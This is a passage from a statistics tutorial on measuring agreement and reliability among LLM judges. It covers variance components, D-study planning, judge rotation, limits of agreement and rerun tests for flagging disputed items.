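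Cached replies can hide the run component. This happened at first in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, where 99.8% of repeat calls returned a stored copy of the earlier reply.

### Estimating the components

Analysis of variance is the oldest way to estimate the components. Take judges P and Q from the first section, which scored four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5. Their averages are 2.5 and 3.5, each half a point from the overall average. The judges' mean square is the sum of those squared distances, times the number of items, divided by one less than the number of judges: 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 1 = 2. Severity offsets raise this figure, but so does disagreement about particular items, so the method subtracts the leftover mean square and divides by the number of items. The leftover mean square is 0 here because Q is always one point above P, so the judge component is (2 − 0) / 4 = 0.5. The same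 steps give an item component of 1.67, and its share of the total, 1.67 / 2.17, is the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77.

With three facets, most people use a mixed model, which standard software fits in one command. In the statistics language R it looks like this:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|wording) + (1|judge)
     + (1|item:wording) + (1|item:judge) + (1|wording:judge)
     + (1|item:wording:judge), data = pilot)
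```

For each bracket, the program estimates the variance of one set of deviations, and whatever remains is the run component. It searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, a method called restricted maximum likelihood (REML). On the tutorial's data, REML and analysis of variance gave the same components to three decimals. REML also works when some ratings are missing. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. However, unreadable replies rarely occur at random, as Devstral Small 2's showed, and no estimator corrects for that.

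#### Negative estimates

Analysis of variance estimates a variance component by subtracting one mean square from another, so the estimate can be negative. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 0.2 points on average over the 15 Thai bar essays, so the judges' mean square is 15 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.3. Their gaps on individual essays, mainly C10 and C5, make the residual mean square at least 0.39. The estimated judge component is therefore (0.3 − 0.39)/15 ≈ −0.006 or lower. Since a true variance cannot be negative, the sensible reading is that disagreement about particular essays could easily produce an average gap of 0.2, and the data show no further difference in severity between the judges.

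The usual remedy for a negative estimate is to report zero, and REML does so automatically. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports zero but keeps the negative value in later calculations. This avoids a bias, because raising negative estimates to zero while leaving overestimates alone makes the total error too large on average. A strongly negative estimate, however, suggests that the model doesn't fit the design.

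#### Few judges

With only three judges, we can't estimate the variance in judge severity well. In the tutorial, the judge component is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the wording component, estimated from four wordings, runs from 0.016 to 0.996. The interactions with items are estimated much better because 120 items contribute to them. For example, the interval for item × judge runs from 0.126 to 0.191.

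Prompt wordings are easier to add than judges. The tutorial recommends six to ten wordings, with two experts checking that they are equivalent. An evaluator with two judges should report the severity offset between them instead of estimating a judge variance component. A pilot of 200 items can measure that offset well.

#### Pass/fail and 1-to-5 scores

The model was designed for scores with equal steps, but it also works for verdicts coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The run component is then the average of $p(1-p)$, which is half of the judge's self-disagreement rate. The average squared difference between two judges' pass probabilities splits into the squared severity offset and the judge-by-item interaction. In the earlier invented batch, judge A passes 94.5% of items on average and judge B passes 87.5%, so the severity offset is 0.07. Its square accounts for about 0.5 of the 4.9 points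 of reproducible disagreement, and judge-by-item interaction accounts for the other 4.4. Correcting the severity offset would therefore remove very little of the reproducible disagreement.

Variance components on this scale change with the pass rate $p$, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Stanford AIMS Lab instead adds the effects on the log-odds scale, where a logistic mixed model can estimate them. The log-odds components leave out chance variation in the verdicts, so a reliability computed from them alone is higher than real verdicts would achieve.

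For scores from 1 to 5, the main danger is crowding at the ends of the scale. If most items get a 5, judges have little room to differ and every variance component shrinks. The tutorial recommends checking the results against a model for ordered categories and reporting the distribution of scores.

### Two coefficients, and what counts as error

A D-study combines the components into an error variance for a planned design with $n_w$ wordings, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. Relative error includes only the components that can change the order of the items:

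$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iwj}}{n_w n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{n_w n_j n_r}$$

Absolute error adds the components that move all items up or down together:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wj}}{n_w n_j}$$

The generalizability coefficient and the dependability coefficient are the item component's share of the total under each definition:

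$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

The generalizability coefficient extends the consistency version of the ICC to several facets, and the dependability coefficient does the same for the absolute-agreement version. The generalizability coefficient suits rankings, and the dependability coefficient suits pass marks and published averages. For one call to one judge in the tutorial, the relative error is 0.386, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the dependability coefficient is 0.67.

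The tutorial compares these figures with the check most studies run, in which the same model scores the same requests repeatedly under one wording. Over five runs, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.91 to 0.94, with a median of 0.93. Both 0.93 and 0.74 are correct, but different things vary in each. The tutorial's variance components give the following results for a single call.

| What may change next time | Stable variance | Error variance | Coefficient |
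|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1.367 | 0.108 | 0.93 |
| Run and wording | 1.243 | 0.232 | 0.84 |
| Run, wording and judge | 1.089 | 0.386 | 0.74 |

As more conditions are allowed to change, some of the variance that counted as stable counts as error instead. A team with one frozen prompt and one judge can legitimately report 0.93 if it also states that a different prompt or model might rank the items differently.

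#### Judges as a fixed panel or as a sample

The last two rows of the table differ in whether the judge is fixed (a chosen panel) or random (a sample of possible raters). *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, explains that fixing a facet removes its main effect from the error and moves its interaction with the items, divided by the number of levels, into the stable part of the score. At least one facet has to stay random, since otherwise there is nothing to generalize over.

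In the tutorial, averaging over four wordings and three models gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 if the models are treated as a sample and 0.98 if they are treated as a fixed panel. The 0.98 applies only to scores from those three models.

The choice between a fixed and a random facet can matter much more than this. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* analysed essays by 30 students of Chinese, scored by seven now-old models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For emails, the reliability of one model's score was 0.65 with the writing task fixed and 0.29 with the task as a random facet. For stories, it was 0.54 and 0.39. Both figures in each pair come from the same scores, but the lower one covers similar writing tasks as well as the ones used.

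If a team deliberately chooses two judges, the limits it sets for them apply only to that pair. If it expects to replace one of them within months, it should also report the figures for random judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats judges as fixed because people choose them deliberately, but its confidence intervals still allow for a change of judge. In simulations where the target was a fixed panel, these intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

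### Planning with a D-study

Dividing the tutorial's components by different numbers of wordings, models and runs gives these predictions.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per item | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
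| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating one configuration five times raises the generalizability coefficient by only 0.04. An unlimited number of runs would not raise it above 0.80, because more runs reduce only the run component. An unlimited number of wordings with one model would give a coefficient of 0.876, slightly lower than that of four calls spread over two wordings and two models.

The size of these gains depends on the variances the author chose. A larger run component would have made repeated runs more useful, but spreading the same calls over new wordings or models would still have done at least as well, because it averages out run noise equally and reduces other errors too. Results on real data are similar. *Ask Which, Not How Good* searched for the best way to split a fixed number of calls between items, judges and runs, and found that one run was best at every budget it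 tried. On questions from MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls per system was 30 items, four judges and one run. Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges also includes a crossed G-study on real scores.

The coefficients apply to scores averaged over the chosen design. If the team will use one judge's score and keep the second judge only as a check, the first row of the table applies, however many judges took part in the pilot.

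### When the aim is to compare systems

So far, the item has been the thing the scores are meant to measure. Many evaluators care about systems instead and grade items only to find out which system is better. The system then takes the item's place in the model, and items become another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives the relative error for a system's average score:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

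Adding items shrinks every term except $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$, the system-by-judge interaction, which is a judge's liking for a particular system. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

however many items the judge scores. The study measured this ceiling with 42 systems on a 0-to-5 scale. Its judges were six current models from two companies, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, plus a weak model, an older one and a second copy of one model served by another provider. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.80 for the six current judges and 0.60 for all nine. Reaching 0.80 with 30 items took five judges from the first group and 25 from the second, so a reliability figure means little unless it comes with a list of the judges.

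A second copy of the same model does not count as a second judge. Two copies disagreed about systems only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

Better grading procedures raised the ceiling without adding judges. On matched MT-Bench data, using the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges, asking judges to choose between two responses raised the ceiling to 0.99. These choices showed position bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. The test therefore supports pairwise grading only if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders.

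### Judge choice against prompt wording in a safety benchmark

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges decided whether 141 responses were safe, under five wordings and with eight repeat calls. Four models wrote the responses (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1), and 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases. This is how the variance divided:

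| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | Under 0.5% |
| Repeat calls | Under 0.5% |

Each remaining source contributed less than 5%. When Messing dropped any one judge, the three components that involve judges still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, so one unusual judge does not explain the result.

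These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's average score, not of single verdicts. In the tutorial, the judge component is 4.8% of the variance of a single score. Averaging one model's scores over 120 items divides the item component and all its interactions by 120 but leaves the judge component unchanged. The judge component then makes up 51% of the variance, wording 35%, items 6% and runs 0.6%. Messing's figures therefore show that the choice of judge matters for a published average and that repeat calls do not. On a single item, however, Messing found run noise to be large.

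For an evaluator who publishes an average, the D-study suggests adding judges first. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but running all five wordings eight times each would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On the same budget, using fewer items and more judges would cut it by 9%.

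Ignoring variance between judges and between prompt wordings also makes confidence intervals too narrow, and adding data makes the problem worse. Messing had LLM judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, and computed intervals from one judge and one wording. At 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average across all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, but did not bring it closer to the overall average.

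The components also help determine how to respond to a disagreement. Messing recommends recalibrating or removing a judge with a large average offset, and reviewing individual cases when the item-by-judge interaction is large. The first response corresponds to a batch alarm and the second to an item flag.

### When the wording matters more

Prompt wording still matters on AILuminate, even though its average effect was small. Wording × judge contributed 12.4% of the variance because rewording shifted individual judges in different directions, and these shifts largely cancelled in the average. Messing also allowed only wordings that kept the task, rubric, answer format and scoring method the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, four such wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off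 before they gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. The size of the wording component depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator includes in the study.

The scale matters less for MMLU. When Messing refitted the model on the log-odds scale, the share of variance due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, but items remained by far the largest source.

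*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested a much wider range of prompts, comparing nine strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or translating the instructions, across 27 languages. The judges were four open models that newer ones have since surpassed: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Over all tasks, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance, the strategy for 1.2% and their interaction for 5.6%. On mathematics, the interaction accounted for 29.7%, more than the judge's 22.2%.

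Gemma probably explains much of that interaction. Under the plainest prompt, it gave maths answers an average of only 2.9 out of 5, although people had written them as correct solutions. Its scores rose into line with the other judges' under different prompts. The maths set was also small, with eight problems per language in each dataset. The effect of translated instructions is harder to dismiss. They raised Gemma's average by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32 on the same material, and averaging the two judges would have shown a modest improvement.

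*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The choice of model was again the largest source of variation, but the effect of the prompt depended on the task. More detailed prompts cut the average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale but barely changed sentiment ratings. When judges checked 600 answers against known solutions, detailed prompts reduced their leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. Since the judges were 96.5% accurate, that share rests on about 21 errors per judge configuration, so a few verdicts can change it substantially.

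Two further comparisons found that the effect of a prompt depended on the model. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of tools, changing the prompt's format changed the judge's alignment score by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and generator. Changing the temperature moved Qwen3-32B's score by at most 0.6. In a replication, however, the gap between formats shrank to 3.9 points on easy queries and 2.4 on medium ones, and the other format scored slightly higher on hard queries. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models. The model usually mattered more than the prompt, but Llama 4 Scout's scores matched the reference scores much better under a small group of prompts than under the rest. For several of the models, averaging over all 58 prompts worked better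 than using any single prompt.

In Yagubyan's test, described in the first section, rewording also changed some majority verdicts. An evaluator should therefore test each wording on every judge and repeat the test when a judge is replaced. A prompt that works well with one model may cause a severity offset in the next.

### Sharing items among judges in rotation

Having every judge on a panel score every item is expensive. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose assigning items to judges in rotation. Suppose a benchmark has 300 items, and three judges score 0.6 points above, at and 0.6 points below their joint average. If each judge scores a different 100 items, the offsets cancel in the benchmark's average, and the evaluator pays for 300 calls instead of 900.

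Assigning a random judge to each call costs the same but leaves some of the offset in. For $n$ questions and $B$ calls per question, with a new response for every call, the variance apart from the choice of questions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{gen} + \sigma^2_{judge} + \sigma^2_{rest}}{nB} \;\text{ at random}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_{gen} + \sigma^2_{rest}}{nB} \;\text{ in rotation}$$

where $\sigma^2_{gen}$ is the variance between responses to the same question. The paper tested this on 80 MT-Bench questions with five judges: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With five calls per question, rotation reduced the variance by roughly a third compared with random assignment. The alternative of a single judge is far worse, because the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance of a system's average score. As the only judge, Qwen ranked itself above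 GPT-5.2, by 8.02 to 7.91. The confidence intervals overlap, but GPT-5.2 as judge put Qwen 2.6 points behind.

Rotation removes only the differences between the judges on the panel. If all five are too lenient, their average is too. Each item's score still contains its judge's severity, so rotation is unsuitable for pass marks. It also leaves no second score to compare, so items can't be flagged for disagreement. An evaluator who also wants to compare judges could rotate them over most items and have all of them score a random sample.

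### Why one judge under one prompt is not enough

A G-study can estimate a judge component only if the judge varies, and a wording component only if the wording does. Some reliability coefficients seem to avoid this requirement, because an evaluator can compute them from one judge's verdicts on a checklist. The best known is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right)$$

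where $K$ is the number of yes/no lines on the checklist, $p_k$ is the share of responses that satisfy line $k$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the responses' total scores. It is high when responses that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them and returned readable verdicts for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of lines, almost always because it credited an answer with a point the answer did not make. KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct labels. The 0.522 does not show that Haiku was unreliable, because a perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20.

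The near-match is partly a coincidence. Haiku's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised the coefficient. Errors scattered independently at the same rate would have given about 0.47. In either case, the formula has no term for the judge, so errors that Haiku repeated within one answer count as differences between answers, errors it repeated on one line count as differences between lines, and the rest count as noise.

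KR-20 depends much more on how widely the answers vary in quality than on the judge's error rate. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% of lines and changed only the spread in answer quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all answers were equally good on average to 0.68 when they ranged from poor to excellent. It was about the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) as for a judge with a 20% error rate that graded a more varied set of answers (0.457).

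The generalizability coefficient, like any reliability ratio, also depends on the mix of items. Zhu raises this objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which varies the prompt properly but still rejects judges whose reliability falls below 0.7. A judge could fail that test because the items were too similar. A limit on disagreement should instead start from the error components, which are in squared points and don't include the spread between items.

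A version of the dependability coefficient that accounts for a pass mark is misleading in a similar way, because it compares squared distances from the pass mark and does not give the probability of a correct decision. At pass marks of four to seven lines out of ten, Haiku's pass/fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, but the coefficient was 0.52 to 0.74 for Haiku and 0.54 to 0.68 for the error-free labels.

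Without reference labels, the way to learn about a single judge is to vary its instructions. Zhu simulated a judge whose scores never change on a rerun but do change with the wording. Repeat calls with the same wording would give it a reliability of 1. A study with 210 responses and three wordings recovered the wording component correctly on average and gave a dependability of 0.865. But three wordings are too few to estimate that component precisely, so the middle 90% of dependability figures from 200 simulated repeats ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

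## Set a limit for a single item

An evaluator who has estimated the variance components can use them to set two useful limits on the gap between two judges' scores for one item. A gap above the narrower limit is larger than reruns alone would usually produce. A gap above the wider limit is unusual even for two judges who regularly disagree about particular items.

### What cancels when two judges score the same item

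Suppose judges $j$ and $k$ each score item $i$ once under wording $w$. Subtracting one score from the other, in the notation of the G-study, gives

$$X_{iwj} - X_{iwk} = \underbrace{(\nu_j - \nu_k) + (\nu_{wj} - \nu_{wk})}_{\text{severity offset}} + \underbrace{(\nu_{ij} - \nu_{ik}) + (\nu_{iwj} - \nu_{iwk})}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k)}_{\text{run noise}}$$

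Four terms cancel in the gap between the two scores because both scores contain them: the overall average, the item's quality, the wording's general effect, and its effect on this item. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, item quality is the largest source of variance in a score, but it doesn't affect the gap. So, unlike a reliability coefficient, a limit on the gap doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad answers.

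The severity offset is the same for every item, so the evaluator can estimate it from the pilot and subtract it. The other terms change from item to item. Variances add even when the scores are subtracted, so the variance of the remaining gap is

$$\sigma^2_D = 2\,(\sigma^2_{ij} + \sigma^2_{iwj} + \sigma^2_{run})$$

If the two judges use different wordings, the item × wording component no longer cancels and belongs inside the bracket too.

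### From a variance to a limit

The standard error of measurement is the typical error of one score, in points. For run noise in the tutorial it is √0.108, or 0.33. The gap between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard deviations, which gives

$$\text{limit} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM} \approx 2.77 \times \text{SEM}$$

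This is the smallest detectable difference, also called the repeatability coefficient or the smallest real difference (Vaz, Falkmer and colleagues, 2013, *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability*). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), a reprint of an international standard for testing laboratories, rounds the factor to 2.8. It sets one limit for two results from the same laboratory and a wider one for results from two laboratories.

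On the tutorial's scale of 0 to 5, the two limits for a pair of judges are as follows.

| Sources of the gap | Variance of the gap | Standard deviation | 95% limit | Items over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run noise only | 2 × 0.108 = 0.216 | 0.46 | 0.91 | About 26% |
| Run noise and both interactions | 2 × 0.334 = 0.668 | 0.82 | 1.60 | 5% |

The last column assumes that the evaluator has removed the offset and that the judges differ as much as the components imply. A team that flagged items using the first limit would send a quarter of all items for review, although most of those gaps are normal for these judges.

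Forgetting to subtract the offset also causes needless reviews. The average scores of the tutorial's three simulated models range from 2.41 to 2.97, so the harshest and most lenient differ by 0.56. Without that correction, the 1.60 limit flags about 10% of items instead of 5%, and the lenient judge gave the higher score on nearly all of the flagged items.

Real judges can disagree much more. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, scored from 0 to 1,000 at temperature 0.7, the run component was 1,877, which gives a limit of 120 points. Adding the judge-by-essay component (3,471) and the judge-by-topic component (245) raises the limit to 207. But the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 219 points apart on average. Without a correction for this offset, the pair would exceed the limit on more than half of the essays.

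### Limits of agreement

An evaluator who doesn't need the components can work from the gaps directly. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed taking the mean gap $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the gaps and expecting 95% of them to lie between

$$\bar{d} - 1.96\,s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{d} + 1.96\,s$$

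Bland and Altman compared two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the correlation was 0.94 and the averages differed by only 2 litres a minute. But the limits of agreement put one device's reading between 80 litres a minute below the other's and 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use.

The same calculation works for LLM judges. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports the mean and standard deviation of the gaps for three pairs of judges, which are enough to calculate the limits.

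| Judges (first minus second) | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.004 | 0.120 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash | −0.122 | 0.090 | −0.30 to 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 Flash | −0.116 | 0.134 | −0.38 to 0.15 |

The two DeepSeek models have almost the same average score, yet they disagree more about individual items than DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini do. After the offsets are removed, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini differ by more than 0.2 on about 3% of items, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini do so on about 14%. A fixed tolerance doesn't account for this difference between pairs. For example, *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, counts any two scores within 0.2 of each other as agreeing. A limit based on data applies only to the pair of judge configurations it was calculated for.

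With one run per judge, limits of agreement cannot show how much of the gap is run noise, so they supply only the wider limit. They are also estimates. Bland and Altman put the standard error of each limit at about $\sqrt{3/n}\,s$, so with 200 pilot items the true value of the tutorial's 1.60 limit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8.

### Three zones

The two limits divide the gaps into three zones. The shares here are for the tutorial's components.

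| Gap, offset removed | Items per 1,000 | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.91 | 735 | Not reproducible, as far as one run can show | Keep the score, and add runs only near a pass mark |
| 0.91 to 1.60 | 215 | Probably reproducible, but ordinary for this pair | Apply the usual rule, such as averaging the two scores |
| Over 1.60 | 50 | Unusual for this pair | Rerun both judges, then have somebody read the item |

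Judges may still disagree about an item when their gap falls in the first zone. In the tutorial, the interactions account for about 68% of the variance of the gap, so two judges who score an item 0.8 apart probably have some stable difference about it.

In the middle zone, reviewing items one at a time is usually a waste of time, because the disagreement comes from how the two models score this kind of item and will recur in the next batch. If the evaluator dislikes the difference, changing the rubric or the judge will help more than correcting 215 scores.

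For the third zone, the laboratory standard gives a sensible sequence of steps. When two laboratories' results are too far apart, each first repeats its own measurement. They then exchange samples or test a material of known value, and if no such material exists, they turn to a third laboratory. The equivalent for LLM judges is to rerun both, check that both received the same complete text and that the script parsed their replies correctly, and only then get another opinion.

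The rerun will often give a smaller gap, because the evaluator picked the item for its large gap, which was partly luck. On average, only 68% of a gap reappears, so items with a gap of 1.60 will average about 1.1 on the rerun, and only about one in five will be over the limit again. The new runs alone are therefore the better guide to the true gap between the judges.

The cost rule for reviews still applies. A team with a pass mark should review an unusual gap only if it could change the result, and should use extra runs on items close to the mark regardless of the gap.

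### How strict to be

The mathematics doesn't require a 95% limit. Hopkins (2000), in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*, argues that it is too strict for a coach deciding whether an athlete has improved. He calculates that the odds of an improvement being real are 39 to 1 when it equals the 95% limit and about 5 to 1 when it is half that size. He suggests acting on a change of 1.5 to 2 times the typical error, rather than the 2.77 times used for the 95% limit. That would put the tutorial's run-noise limit between 0.5 and 0.66.

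A coach watches one athlete, but an evaluator may screen 10,000 items. At that scale, the same percentage produces many flags even if nothing has changed since the pilot.

| Standard deviations | Limit | Flags in 10,000 ordinary items | Review cost at 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 2.11 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 27 | 54 |

If an error costs 20, as in the earlier examples, the 500 reviews recover their cost only if they correct at least 50 errors that would have changed a decision. The evaluator can't tell from the limit whether they will, and needs human labels to find out. Until those labels exist, the team can set the limit according to how many reviews it can afford.

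### Take the limit from the pilot's own gaps

The counts in that table depend on the tails of a normal distribution, but real gaps often have more extreme values. One bad reading can also distort the standard deviation. Among Bland and Altman's 17 pairs of repeat readings on the smaller device, 16 differed by no more than 33 litres a minute and one differed by 96. They suspected a technical fault but kept that pair, which gave a repeatability limit of 56 litres a minute instead of about 33. A truncated reply that a script reads as a zero would inflate a judge's limit in the same way and could hide real problems.

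The alternative is to sort the pilot gaps and use a percentile as the limit. According to *Nonparametric Limits of Agreement in Method Comparison Studies*, researchers often use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles when the gaps are not normally distributed and no transformation helps. To flag 5% of items, an evaluator with 200 pilot items can subtract the offset from each gap, ignore the signs and use the tenth-largest gap as the limit. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the limit depends on so few items that it might flag anywhere from about 2.5% to 8% of future ones. A 1% limit would depend on only two items, so the pilot should be several times larger.

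### Whole-number scores

Most judges return whole numbers, so the limits of 0.91 and 1.60 become "any difference" and "two points or more". In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, three LLM judges using a five-point scale gave identical scores 59% of the time and scores within one point 92% of the time. The first rule would therefore flag 41% of comparisons and the second 8%. The normal curve predicts 26% and 5% for the tutorial, where the average squared gap is about the same as in *M-GATE* (at least 0.65). On such a coarse scale, counting the gaps in the pilot is easier and more accurate than using the normal curve.

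When scores are whole numbers, subtracting an offset can flag a gap in one direction but not an equal gap in the other. With an offset of 0.56, a two-point gap becomes 1.44 and passes if the lenient judge scored higher, but becomes 2.56 and is flagged if the lenient judge scored lower. This is correct, because a lower score from the lenient judge is more surprising, but reviewers should know about it or the flags will look inconsistent. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation*, a study of satisfaction ratings by doctors and patients, recommends a bar chart of the gaps alongside the limits of agreement. For whole numbers, this chart shows most of what an evaluator needs.

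### Error that changes along the scale

Judges often disagree by different amounts about weak, middling and strong items, so a single limit won't suit them all. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings concentrate near the top of the scale, where two judges have little room to differ. A limit that suits the middle of the scale will flag almost nothing near the top.

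The offset can also change with the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include many whose raters happened to be generous. Sunkavalli repeated the test on English essays with two human scores each, using one score to sort the essays and the other to measure the judges. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. If one judge in a pair compresses the scale more than the other, subtracting a constant offset leaves false flags at both ends.

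The standard check for uneven error is to plot each gap against the average of the two scores. Plotting it against one judge's score creates a trend even when none exists. *Reliability of mobility measures in older medical patients with cognitive impairment* treats a rank correlation above 0.1 between the size of the gap and the average score as a sign of uneven error. This catches errors that grow steadily with the score. On a scale with a floor and a ceiling, however, the gaps may be largest in the middle, and the correlation can then be close to zero. Bland and Altman's remedy of taking logarithms is similarly limited, because it suits errors that grow in proportion to the score. For a rating scale, it is safer to split the pilot into low, middle and high scores and give each band its own offset and limit. With a pilot of 200 items, each band has only about 67 items, so its limit is uncertain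 by roughly a third of a point in either direction.

### What averaging runs buys

Averaging several calls per judge shrinks the two limits by very different amounts. These are the tutorial's figures.

| Calls per judge | Run-noise limit | Limit for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.60 |
| 4 with one wording | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 4 with a different wording each | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited, one wording | 0 | 1.32 |

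Four runs halve the first limit, so the evaluator can tell much smaller gaps from noise, but they barely change the second. As in the D-study, spreading the calls over several wordings lowers the second limit more than rerunning one wording.

Limits have to be calculated for the kind of score the team will use, single or averaged. Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual*, warn that limits calculated from averages are too narrow for single measurements. A team that averages five runs in the pilot and then grades with one will flag too many items. Repeat runs also can't make up for having too few items. Bland and Altman cite an extreme example, a comparison of two heart monitors that used 2,390 observations from seven patients. A pilot with hundreds of runs on seven items would have the same problem.

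### Pass/fail verdicts: the rerun test

Pass/fail verdicts have no gap to compare with a limit, so the evaluator can instead run each judge five more times on the disputed item and count the passes. Suppose judge A passes it five times and judge B never does. If the judges were equally likely to pass the item, all 252 ways of placing the five passes among the ten runs would be equally likely. Only two of these give all the passes to one judge, so the probability of a split this extreme is 2/252, or 0.008. This calculation is Fisher's exact test.

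| Passes by A, out of 5 | Passes by B, out of 5 | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 |

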